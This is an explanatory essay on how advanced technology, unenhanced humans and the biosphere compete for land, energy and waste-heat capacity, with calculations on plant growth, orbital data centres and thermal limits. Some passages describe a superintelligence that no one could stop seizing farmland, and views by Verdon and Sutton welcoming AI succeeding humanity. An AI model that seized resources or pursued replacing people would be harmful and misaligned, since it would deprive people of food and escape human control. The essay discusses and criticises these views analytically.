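# Competition for resources between advanced technology, people and the biosphere

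## What people, living things and machines compete for

The debate over advanced technology and natural resources concerns whether technology could come to serve its own growth at the expense of food, energy and a habitable Earth. People, other living things and machines all depend on energy, land, water and materials. A field can grow wheat, carry a forest or hold solar panels, but it cannot do all three at full yield. Machines can compete for these resources without wanting anything, if their owners keep using resources to build and run more of them or the machines are programmed to do so.

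The biosphere and unenhanced humans both stand to lose from competition with advanced technology for resources. The biosphere is all living things on Earth and the conditions that keep them alive. Unenhanced humans are people with ordinary bodies and minds, who need food, water and a narrow range of temperatures. The worry is mostly about unbounded growth, meaning growth in energy use, machinery or population with no planned limit. Growth towards a planned limit can also do harm, but people can at least work out that harm in advance.

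Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the biological limits of their bodies and minds. It is relevant to competition for resources because people with altered bodies might live much longer, use much more energy, or no longer need farmland. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every mental task, might also compete with people for resources. Whether it would leave people their food and water depends largely on alignment, the work of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity want.

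The idea that population growth strains a fixed supply of land goes back to Thomas Malthus, a British cleric who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow exponentially while food production grows only linearly. He expected famine or some other harsh check to close the gap. Transpolitica's *Towards abundant food*, a chapter of a transhumanist manifesto, grants that such forecasts have failed so far but warns against complacency. It expects better healthcare to cut death rates, which could raise world population growth from about 220,000 people a day to about 350,000, or another billion every eight years.

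### The energy budget

Power, measured in watts (joules per second), puts sunlight, machines and human bodies on one scale.

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 1,360 W to each square metre facing it. The Earth intercepts this light over the area of a disc, which is a quarter of the planet's surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, or roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The Earth therefore receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W in total.

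Technology uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ W. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) uses a figure of 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours for the world's energy consumption in 2022, which averages out to this rate. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives a total of just over 600 exajoules for 2025, or 1.9 × 10¹³ W. Statisticians count some fuels differently, but 2 × 10¹³ W is close enough for what follows. Nearly all of this energy ends up as waste heat. That is a trivial 0.04 W per square metre of the Earth's surface at present, but energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years.

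A human body runs on about 100 W, which is roughly 2,070 kilocalories of food a day. Eight billion bodies therefore need 8 × 10¹¹ W.

Technology uses about 25 times the power of all human bodies put together, which is equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Neither figure is a good measure of how much technology competes with living things, though the first can be used to alarm people and the second to reassure them. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. They come from plants that grew in the distant past, so burning them takes no food directly from anyone living now, although it does harm through the climate. A good part of the energy also goes to keeping people fed and warm. The second figure compares technology's power use with all the sunlight that reaches the planet, hardly any of which can become food.

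### From sunlight to plant growth

Almost all food chains depend on primary production, the plant growth that sunlight powers. Ecologists usually measure net primary production, what remains after plants use some of the energy for their own upkeep.

Photosynthesis converts very little sunlight into chemical energy. According to Kleidon (2022), *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?*, the first stage, in which light splits water, keeps 76 to 94% of the energy the leaf has absorbed. By the time the plant has made sugar, only 34% remains. Leaves can use only about 55% of the solar spectrum, which reduces the maximum efficiency to below 19%. Real ecosystems mostly convert less than 3%, and Kleidon puts the average for all land at 0.6%.

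Air and water account for most of that last, large drop. Light plays little part, since deserts have plenty of it and grow almost nothing. A leaf loses water vapour as it takes in carbon dioxide, at a fairly constant rate of one kilogram of water for every two grams of carbon gained. About 66,000 cubic kilometres of water evaporate from land each year. If most of that passes through plants, they can take up some 131 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which is close to a separate published estimate of 123 billion for the actual uptake. The limit is therefore set by rainfall and by how fast moving air exchanges gases with the leaves.

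Total sunlight is a poor measure of scarcity. Dividing the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W that reaches Earth among eight billion people gives each person 21 megawatts, but most of that falls on ocean, sand, ice and cloud, or on leaves that lack the water to use it.

Solar panels avoid the bottleneck because they need neither rain nor carbon dioxide. Kleidon calculates that panels of 20% efficiency could supply 18 terawatts, his figure for current human energy demand, from 550,000 square kilometres. This is about the size of France and less than half a percent of the world's land.

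### How much plant growth and land people already take

The standard measure of how much plant growth people take from ecosystems is human appropriation of net primary production. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the plant growth that land would have without human use, minus the growth that remains in ecosystems after harvest. It has two parts: the plant growth people harvest or kill while harvesting, and the growth lost or gained because people have converted the land.

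Potential plant growth on land in 2020 was an estimated 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon. People took 19% of this, or 11.7 billion tonnes, of which harvest accounted for 10.3 billion and land conversion for the rest. At Kleidon's 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, people took about 14.5 of a potential 77 terawatts. That is about eighteen times the 0.8 terawatts of food that human bodies need. Livestock feed, timber, firewood, fibre, crop residues and losses make up most of the difference.

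People use a larger share of the land than the 19% suggests. Crops cover 15.7 million square kilometres, grazing 47.1 million, forestry 19.9 million, and settlements and infrastructure 1.6 million. These add up to 84.3 million of 131.6 million square kilometres (roughly the world's ice-free land), or 64%. People take 68% of potential growth on cropland, but only 15% on grazing land and 11% in managed forests. By region, the share of potential growth taken ranges from 13% in Russia and Central Asia to 30% in Asia and 36% in Europe.

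Other estimates are around the same level. Kleidon cites a published range of 13 to 25%. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), the online companion to a yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives 21%. The previous year's assessment gave 30%, as reported in the Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025). Land use does not change that fast, so a change of data or method is the more likely explanation. The baseline matters too. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* gives 55 billion tonnes as the yearly growth in the Holocene, the stable climatic period of roughly the last 11,700 years, and 11.7 billion tonnes is also 21% of that. About a fifth seems a fair reading of these estimates.

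People take about a fifth of Holocene plant growth. Scientists who work on planetary boundaries, proposed limits within which the Earth should stay stable, set the safe level at 10%. That level is a judgement about risk, and I would not read it as a point at which ecosystems fail. Local conditions give a firmer picture.

Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, modelled the whole land surface year by year from 1600 and compared each area with local thresholds for degradation. They found 60% of the land past its local threshold and 38% at high risk.

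So far, people rather than machines have been taking from the biosphere, mostly for food, feed and wood. All settlements and infrastructure occupy little more than 1% of the land. Technology could take more if it drew its energy from living plants. Ecosystems now retain about 62 terawatts of potential plant growth, and replacing fossil fuels with wood and crops would use just over a quarter of that, before conversion losses.

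Technology can also increase total plant growth. Irrigation and fertiliser raise growth on Asian cropland by about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year above what the natural vegetation would have produced. Kleidon estimates that using all the water that now runs off the continents could raise plant growth on land by about a third, and that desalination plants powered by 177,000 square kilometres of solar panels could replace that runoff. These estimates are upper bounds from a simple calculation. Matej and colleagues also note that growth above the natural level generally indicates heavy use of water, fertiliser or pesticides, which harms biodiversity.

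The table divides each flow among eight billion people.

| Flow | Total power | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 21 MW |
| Sunlight that land absorbs | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ W | 2.6 MW |
| Potential plant growth on land | 7.7 × 10¹³ W | 9.6 kW |
| Technology's energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 2.5 kW |
| Plant growth that people take | 1.45 × 10¹³ W | 1.8 kW |
| Food energy of human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 100 W |

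The sunlight that falls on land carries about 270 times as much power as the plant growth it supports. Machines can use the sunlight directly, but unenhanced humans and nearly all other living things have to live on the smaller amount, at least while food comes from plants.

### Four ways of losing a resource

The supply of some inputs to production grows when people invest in them. In 1980 the American professors Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon bet on the prices of five metals. All five prices had fallen by 1990, as Transpolitica recounts, although Ehrlich had expected growing scarcity to raise them. Investment cannot increase the supply of land or sunlight, which economists therefore call irreproducible factors. When a growing user needs more of one, somebody else ends up with less, and this can happen in four ways.

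People can be outbid for the land that grows their food. A square metre of solar panel yields about 33 W on Kleidon's assumptions, while a square metre of cropland yields about half a watt of harvested plant matter, residues included. Electricity and grain are different goods, so this sixty-to-one ratio doesn't predict their prices, but it shows why a landowner might rent a field to a power company. The company might sell its output to data centres, which the Energy Institute lists among the new drivers of electricity demand. Such deals are legal, but they could make food so expensive that some people's incomes fall below subsistence, the least income on which a person can stay alive. People who own land or a share in the machines have some protection.

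An army can take land by force without paying for it, and so could a superintelligence that no one was able to stop. A title deed then protects the owner only as far as someone can enforce it. Whether the owner is displaced depends on whether the stronger party wants to take the land and whether anyone can prevent it.

People can also lose the use of a resource they still own. If the air grows too hot or the rain fails, a farmer may still own the field and have money in the bank but will have no harvest. Balbi and Lingam study an extreme case, in which a planet's energy use keeps growing until the heat makes it uninhabitable, though no one in their model intends to take anything from anyone else. Private ownership does little to prevent this kind of loss because the heat from one owner's machines warms everyone's land, so only a limit that binds all users would work.

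Lastly, people may choose to give the resource up. They might sell farmland because they prefer what the money buys, have fewer children, or exchange their bodies for ones that run on electricity. It is hard to call this a wrong if they choose freely and knowingly. But how free the choice is depends on the alternative. A family that sells its land to pay for food has really been outbid. The choice also binds people's descendants, who had no say in it.

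Other species have no money, legal title or vote, so most of these distinctions make no difference to them. A wolf loses its forest whether a timber company buys the land or seizes it.

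## The case for growth without a ceiling

Advocates of unbounded growth think none of these losses has to happen. They expect a richer and more capable civilisation to open up new resources faster than it uses the old ones. They also see harm in stopping, since people would go on ageing and dying because nobody had developed the technology to prevent it.

### What the advocates want to grow

The philosopher Max More (1996), president of the Extropy Institute, made "Boundless Expansion" the first principle of *The Extropian Principles*, one of the transhumanist movement's early programmes. He wanted to expand "extropy", his word for a set of goods that includes intelligence, energy, vitality and opportunity. More denied that resource limits are fixed. He argued that when something becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it, replace it or invent something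 better, so nobody needs to restrain growth. He also argued that migration into space would add far more energy and material. His reading list included a book by Julian Simon, who had won the bet on metal prices.

In version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) renamed one principle "Perpetual Progress" and added that he saw no shortage of resources for growth. More (2000) explained in an email that the old name had made some people think extropians wanted to "pave over the universe". Both the old and new versions of the principle include the aim of "advancing without end".

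Transpolitica's *Towards abundant energy* is more cautious. It accepts that greenhouse gases threaten human flourishing and calls for an urgent switch to clean energy, but says there is no need to "slam on the brakes". The chapter on food cites a calculation that in 2018 people used 1.7 times what the planet's productive land and sea could regenerate. It supports abundance for everyone but says that achieving it will take hard decisions.

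In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential human lives are lost by delaying the use of the stars' energy, which now goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated human lives at once. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ lives. If people kept biological bodies and each star supported ten billion of them, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

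Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses almost none of the value that extinction would destroy. He estimates that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He makes an exception for anyone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They have a reason to hurry, because people alive today will die of old age unless the technology arrives soon.

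By Bostrom's figures, a star could support 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones. He does not draw the implication, but anyone who wanted only to maximize the number of lives would give the sunlight to computers and leave none for the farms that unenhanced humans depend on.

Effective accelerationists want civilisation to capture more free energy, meaning energy available to do work. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). He starts from research on how matter reorganises itself when energy flows through it, and infers that the universe favours arrangements that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one such arrangement, and he treats intelligence and capitalism as later and better ones. He concludes that people should help this process along and look beyond Earth,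 because most free energy lies there.

A reader's comment below the post compares this reasoning to that of a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The objection seems right to me, since a process can be likely without being good. A forest fire also turns free energy into entropy very quickly, but that doesn't make it good.

Verdon has a better argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He argues that competing firms are more likely than regulators to find good uses for resources, because regulators work from crude models of a complex economy. This is close to More's point about prices and has the same gap. Prices restrain only those who have to pay them, and nobody pays for warming the air unless a government imposes a charge.

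*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), proposes raising everyone to "our" level of energy use and then multiplying the total by 1,000. Bradley (2023) quotes the passage with approval in *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen regards technology as the solution to environmental damage and sustainability as one of its enemies. A thousand times present energy use is 2 × 10¹⁶ W, about as much as all the sunlight that land absorbs. The waste heat from using that much energy on Earth would be ruinous, so nearly all of the growth would have to happen elsewhere.

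### Efficiency and the demand it creates

The advocates' best evidence that growth can spare nature comes from farming. According to data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, world cereal harvests have more than tripled since 1961, while the area under cereals has grown by only about a seventh. Growing today's harvest at 1961 yields would take about 15 million square kilometres more land, nearly as much as all present cropland.

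Without the better yields, food would have cost more and people would have bought less of it, so farmers would not have grown as much grain as that comparison assumes. James Stevenson and colleagues allowed for this in a 2013 study of the Green Revolution, the spread of improved crop varieties in poorer countries. They estimated that the new varieties had saved only 180,000 to 270,000 square kilometres of land by 2004. Their figure leaves out the separate effect of fertiliser, so it is not a direct correction of the larger one, but it suggests the simple comparison greatly overstates the saving.

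The economist William Stanley Jevons described a stronger form of this response in *The Coal Question* (1865). Engines that burned less coal for the same work made steam power cheap enough for many new uses, and Britain burned more coal than before.

Whether greater efficiency raises or lowers total energy use depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose energy is the main cost of a service, and engineers increase the service from each unit of energy by a factor of η. The price of the service falls by the same factor. If demand grows by a factor of ηⁿ, total energy use changes by a factor of ηⁿ⁻¹. Doubling efficiency cuts energy use by 38% when n is 0.3, but raises it by 41% when n is 1.5.

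People can eat only so much bread, so n is low for staple foods and better yields save some land. Demand for computing seems to have no such ceiling. Van Berkel (2026) reports in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that the power used to train the largest AI models is growing 2.2-fold a year, even though each generation of chips does more work per watt. Efficiency therefore protects land better where human appetite limits demand than where an owner can always use another machine.

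### Substitution and the case of fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen in a form their roots can absorb. Farmers once got it from manure, from crops such as beans, and from mined deposits, mainly in Chile. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that these deposits would run out and leave wheat-eating nations hungry. Fritz Haber then found a way to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃), and Carl Bosch had the process working on an industrial scale by 1913. Roughly half the world's people now depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen.

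This may be the advocates' best example. Crookes was right that the deposits were limited, but chemists removed the limit. Ammonia production, however, takes about 2% of the world's energy, mostly as fossil fuel, and fertiliser that washes off fields feeds algae that suffocate life in rivers and coastal waters. Chemists had replaced a scarce mineral with a lot of energy, and desalination uses energy in the same way to relieve shortages of fresh water. If enough energy can substitute for most other scarce resources, it makes sense that Andreessen and Verdon put energy first.

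Some things have no substitute at any price. No other element can replace phosphorus in a living cell, and a species that needs old forest cannot live in a synthetic version of it. Substitution has helped human food supplies much more than it has helped other species.

### Moving computing into orbit

Efficiency and substitution make Earth's resources go further, while expansion into space adds new ones. J. N. Nielsen's philosophical argument for expansion, in a 2015 essay for the space blog Centauri Dreams, is that life on one planet forces people to choose between incompatible uses of the same resources, and leaving it reduces the need to choose. The most ambitious plans end in a Dyson swarm, a mass of collectors around the Sun that would capture most of its light. Companies are starting with data centres in space, because information weighs nothing and can be sent back to Earth by laser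 or radio.

An orbital data centre is a satellite or cluster of satellites carrying chips, solar panels and radiators. Most designs use a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles and can keep the panels in almost constant sunlight. Google says a panel there can produce up to eight times as much power as one on the ground (Scripps News, *Could AI data centers run in space?*, 2026). Turyshev calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that each megawatt of computing needs 5,640 square metres of new panels, allowing for ageing, conversion losses and time in the Earth's shadow.

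Cooling is harder than the coldness of space suggests. Air and water carry heat away from chips on the ground, but a vacuum cannot, so the satellite has to radiate all its heat. A surface of area A at absolute temperature T gives off

P = εσAT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴ and ε, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface radiates. Van Berkel's ideal radiator at 370 K (97 °C) sheds 40 kW from 38 square metres, which scales to about 940 square metres per megawatt. Turyshev gets about 1,500 at 350 K, because real surfaces radiate imperfectly and do not face empty space in every direction. His full estimate is 2,500 square metres, once the radiator also has to deal with heat from the Sun and Earth and from the satellite's own equipment.

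Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so running the radiator at 385 K instead of 350 K cuts the ideal area by almost a third, but the chips must be hotter still for heat to flow out of them. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the solar panels and letting the panels radiate the heat. This is at least plausible, since Turyshev's panels already have more than twice the area of his radiators. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) still calls heat a potentially major engineering challenge.

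Cooling looks solvable, but radiators add mass and somebody has to pay to launch it. Turyshev puts the whole satellite at 34 to 59 kg for each kilowatt of computing. Orbit can compete only if

(launch cost per kg + building cost per kg) × kg per kW ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kW

before the costs of communications and operation. With 40 kg per kilowatt, and ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, launching and building together may cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kg. The advertised price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch is 3.4 to 13.5 times that, before anyone has built a satellite.

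Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kg (they are now $1,500 to $2,900), according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* (2026). Van Berkel calculates that launching a gigawatt of computing at $200 per kg would cost $2 billion, while building a data centre of that size on the ground costs $35 to $60 billion. But his calculation uses a mass of 10 kg per kilowatt, a figure claimed by Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the launch would cost $8 billion at $200 per kg and $60 to $116 billion at today's prices. Cheaper launches could make orbital computing competitive, especially if satellites also become much lighter.

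The feasibility of computing in orbit also depends on the kind of computing. Training a large model requires thousands of machines to exchange data constantly, while inference, or running a finished model, requires less exchange. Van Berkel compares how much data half the machines could send to the other half at once. Among 8,000 racks on the ground, the network has at least 4,000 parallel paths between the halves. Among 8,000 satellites that each link only to their neighbours, he counts about 89 in a flat formation and 400 in a cube. He concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete. Turyshev is more favourable to long training runs because they exchange little data with the ground, but his measure leaves out traffic between satellites, which van Berkel identifies as the bottleneck.

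Very little of this hardware is in orbit yet. The startup Starcloud launched one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a test satellite with four of its own chips. According to Scripps News, project director Travis Beals said the chips could run for about 15 minutes before shutting down to cool.

The plans are far larger. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to operate a constellation of up to one million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. The company must have one in service by 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites* (2026) reports that Musk has promised a first launch in late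 2027. Blue Origin has applied for another 51,600 satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Much depends on SpaceX's large Starship rocket, which reached orbit in September 2026 and released 26 satellites before an engine shutdown cut the mission short, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits Space Race Weekly*.

*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Live Trading News, 2026) estimates that SpaceX's Starmind, if fully built, would supply 175 gigawatts of computing, about three times the average power of all the world's data centres combined in 2025. Solar panels on the ground could supply the same power from about 5,300 square kilometres, at the 33 W per square metre that Kleidon's figures imply, an area equal to 0.03% of the world's cropland. Even a terawatt of AI would need only about 30,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium.

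So the million satellites would save very little land. Turyshev points out that companies on the ground often lack timely grid connections and equipment more than energy. Moving to orbit would mainly help them avoid those delays, local opposition and limits on cooling water. The benefit to the biosphere would come much later, if energy use grew so large that its waste heat mattered.

Expansion also begins with resources taken from Earth. Fuel is a fairly small part of these. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift perhaps 200 tonnes, so a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt would use as much energy in about four months of computing as its launch fuel contained. Replacing satellites takes more resources, because they last only about five years in low orbit. At the same weight per kilowatt, the full constellation would weigh seven million tonnes, so SpaceX would have to replace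 1.4 million tonnes a year, equal to about 2% of the world's output of new aluminium.

The old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation by US government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year left aluminium oxide particles that changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5 °C. The simulation also showed a benefit, a weaker springtime ozone hole. The load from these satellites would be 140 times as large, so the simulation is a poor guide to its effects.

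Building in space also does not remove industry from the ground. If demand keeps growing, companies may build in both places. Industry would move from Earth to orbit if orbit became cheaper, or if governments imposed the limits on growth at home that More hoped to avoid.

### Partners or successors

The advocates disagree about who will enjoy the growth. Transpolitica expects the quality of life to rise everywhere as the population grows. More hoped that people would merge voluntarily with their machines, though he also called humanity a transitory stage in the evolution of intelligence. Nielsen expects people to branch into many forms as they spread beyond the solar system. Ordinary people have a place in all these futures, at least if those who refuse or cannot afford enhancement keep enough to live on.

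Others are content for machines to take over. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon claims no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars. He dismisses the worry that these successors might feel nothing, arguing that unconscious machines would lose out to conscious ones, but he gives no evidence for this. If he is wrong, machines that feel nothing could replace everyone able to benefit from growth.

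Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks AI or enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humanity has no single authority to decide whether this happens, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, and that they won't stop at the human level. He expects the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power over time, and he urges people to welcome the change and prepare for it.

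Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and writer, supports such growth on the condition that it leads to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He doubts that a race between companies would produce one, so he favours international coordination, which Verdon would resist.

The case for succession has some force. If experience and understanding are what matter, it is hard to see why they must stay in human bodies, and parents do not usually mind that their children will outlive them. But children do not normally take their parents' food. The comparison might justify successors who come after people, but it does not justify starving people who are still alive. Sutton's prediction is also a weak reason to welcome the outcome, because something inevitable can still be bad. Anyone who does accept replacement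 does not need efficiency, substitution or expansion to prevent conflict over resources, and may see the loss of farmland to machines as fair.

Verdoux (2009), a transhumanist, rejects the optimism on which most other transhumanists rely. *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* argues that believers in progress count the problems technology solves and forget how many it created. Early supporters of the petrol car expected it to reduce pollution by clearing horse manure from the streets. Verdoux also notes that Bostrom listed 23 kinds of threat to humanity's survival or potential, most of them technological, compared with one or two before 1945. The length of a list is weak evidence of danger, because one author may divide threats more finely than another. Verdoux's stronger evidence is a set of published estimates of the chance of extinction, which he reads as rising, though these are also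 guesses.

Verdoux still supports human enhancement. He thinks it may make self-destruction more likely than it is today, but that giving up advanced technology, or carrying on as now, would be more dangerous. This claim is much weaker than More's. It supports developing some technologies with care, but not the expectation that growth without limit will leave enough for everyone else.

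## The argument from physical limits

Even if prices and invention can overcome every shortage, as advocates of growth argue, almost all the energy people use still ends up as heat. The Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so extra heat warms the planet until it loses as much as it gains. If energy use on Earth keeps growing by a steady percentage each year, the surface must eventually become too hot for people and almost everything else alive.

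Clean energy does not prevent this heating. A fusion reactor emits no carbon dioxide, but its electricity ends up as heat, just as electricity from coal does. An economy run by a well-meaning government would also heat the planet as much as one run by an indifferent machine, if both used the same amount of power.

### Early forecasts and their errors

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko addressed the problem while studying ice ages in *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth* (1969). He calculated that a 1.6% fall in sunlight could let ice spread from the poles to the equator. He noted that people were also adding heat. In less than two hundred years, at the growth rate of the time, that heat would be comparable with the energy coming from the Sun. Well before then, it would rule out another ice age and begin to melt the polar ice.

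Three years later, Budyko (1972) calculated in *The Influence of Man on the Climate* that growth of 6% a year would lead to a "heat barrier" within about a century. He mentioned solar energy as a way round it. He also warned that such forecasts are conditional, because people who see a disastrous change of climate coming will probably alter their economy before it happens.

Others derived the limit from population growth. Time magazine reported a half-serious calculation by the physicist John Fremlin in which 60 million billion people live 120 to the square metre in 2,000-storey buildings, and their heat makes the Earth's surface glow orange-red. Fremlin expected growth to reach this point in less than 1,000 years.

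The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, put the limit much lower. He judged that the Earth could not warm by more than about 1 °C without severe changes to sea level, cloud and rainfall. One degree is about 0.3% of the Earth's absolute temperature. The heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so people could add heat equal to only about 1.2% of incoming sunlight, or 2.1 × 10¹⁵ W. That was 317 times the world's energy use at the time. If energy use grew by 7% a year, the rate in Western countries, it would reach this limit in 82 years.

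Von Hoerner's physics was sound, but he greatly overestimated how fast energy use would grow. At his rate, it would have increased about fortyfold by 2025, whereas it actually tripled. Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated his calculation in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018), using 2% annual growth and a warming limit of 12 K (12°C), near which heat stress would make most of the planet unlivable for mammals. They calculated that non-solar energy use would cause this much warming by 2370, or by 2290 if growth continued at 2.6%, the average since 1850.

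Balbi and Lingam, whose paper appeared in 2024 and, revised, in 2025, extended the argument to any Earth-like planet.

### The heat balance

At a steady temperature, the Earth loses as much heat as it gains. For an average square metre of its surface,

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is the heat gained. S is the 1,360 W of sunlight on each square metre facing the Sun, and dividing by 4 averages it over the whole globe. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, which is about 0.3. Q is the waste heat that technology adds per square metre.

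The right side is the heat lost. T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, now about 288 K (15 °C), and σ is the constant from the radiator formula. The surface gives off σT⁴, or 390 W per square metre, but greenhouse gases stop some of it, and τ is the fraction that escapes to space. Sunlight supplies about 238 W per square metre, so τ is now 238 ÷ 390, or 0.61.

Let T₀ be the temperature without waste heat. Then

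S(1 − A)/4 = τσT₀⁴

Dividing the first equation by this one removes τ and σ:

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S)

Taking the fourth root and subtracting 1 gives the fractional warming:

(T − T₀)/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Warming of six kelvins would raise Earth's average surface temperature of 288 K by 2.1%. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, and 1.021 to the fourth power is 1.086, so Q, the heat technology releases, must equal 8.6% of absorbed sunlight, or about 20 W per square metre. That is about 500 times the current 0.04 W per square metre, or nine doublings.

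If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the time needed is

t = ln(Q/Q₀)/ln(1 + g)

where Q₀ is today's waste heat. The answer is about 315 years at 2% growth, 65 years at 10% and 24 years at 30%.

The same formula gives about 0.01 K of warming from waste heat at present. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4 °C since the nineteenth century because of greenhouse gases. According to Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the Earth now absorbs about 1 W per square metre more than it emits, some 25 times the heat from technology. Burning coal warms the Earth both ways, but mostly through carbon dioxide. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2015 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuel traps more heat within months than the burning released, and more than 100,000 times as much over its whole time in the atmosphere. Replacing coal with nuclear power is therefore an excellent way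 to limit warming this century. It would fail only if energy use kept growing for a very long time, or grew very fast.

### How much warming is too much

The six-kelvin threshold rests on a study by Strona and Bradshaw (2018), *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change*. They built 2,000 virtual Earths, each with thousands of land species linked in food webs, and took the species' temperature limits from data on real plants and animals. Then they heated half and cooled the rest in steps of about 0.01 °C. In one version a species died out only when the temperature passed its limits, while in the other it could also die out from losing its food.

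When species could also die out from losing their food, diversity collapsed at around 5 °C of heating. Even species modelled on tardigrades, tiny animals that survive extreme heat, died out far below their own limits. Plants were a weak point because their typical upper limit was 24 °C, compared with 35 °C for animals. Strona and Bradshaw note that the worst known mass extinction, at the end of the Permian period 252 million years ago, came with warming of about 6 °C.

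Strona and Bradshaw's threshold for a complete collapse is probably too low. In their model, the cooling after the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs was three times the amount needed to destroy planetary life, yet mammals, birds and many others survived. They explain that life survived in refuges, because the real temperature change varied from place to place, whereas the change on their virtual Earths was almost uniform.

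The threshold makes little difference to the date, which depends far more on the growth rate. Warming of twelve kelvins takes twice as much waste heat as warming of six, and at 2% growth waste heat doubles in about 35 years.

In another respect, the formula underestimates warming, because it holds τ and A fixed. Warmer air carries more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Climate scientists estimate that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 W per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C. If waste heat has a similar effect, about 8 W per square metre would be enough to cause six kelvins of warming, and 2% growth would reach that level in about 265 years instead of 315.

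Balbi and Lingam's outer limit is the moist greenhouse. In this state the upper atmosphere becomes wet enough for sunlight to split water molecules and for their hydrogen to escape into space, so the planet slowly loses its oceans. Researchers have commonly placed its onset at a surface temperature near 340 K (67 °C). Reaching that temperature would take about 225 W per square metre by the simple formula, nearly as much as the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

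| Annual growth | Doubling time | Years to 6 K of warming | Years to 340 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 627 | 867 |
| 2% | 35 years | 315 | 436 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 65 | 91 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 24 | 33 |
| 100% | 1 year | 9 | 12 |

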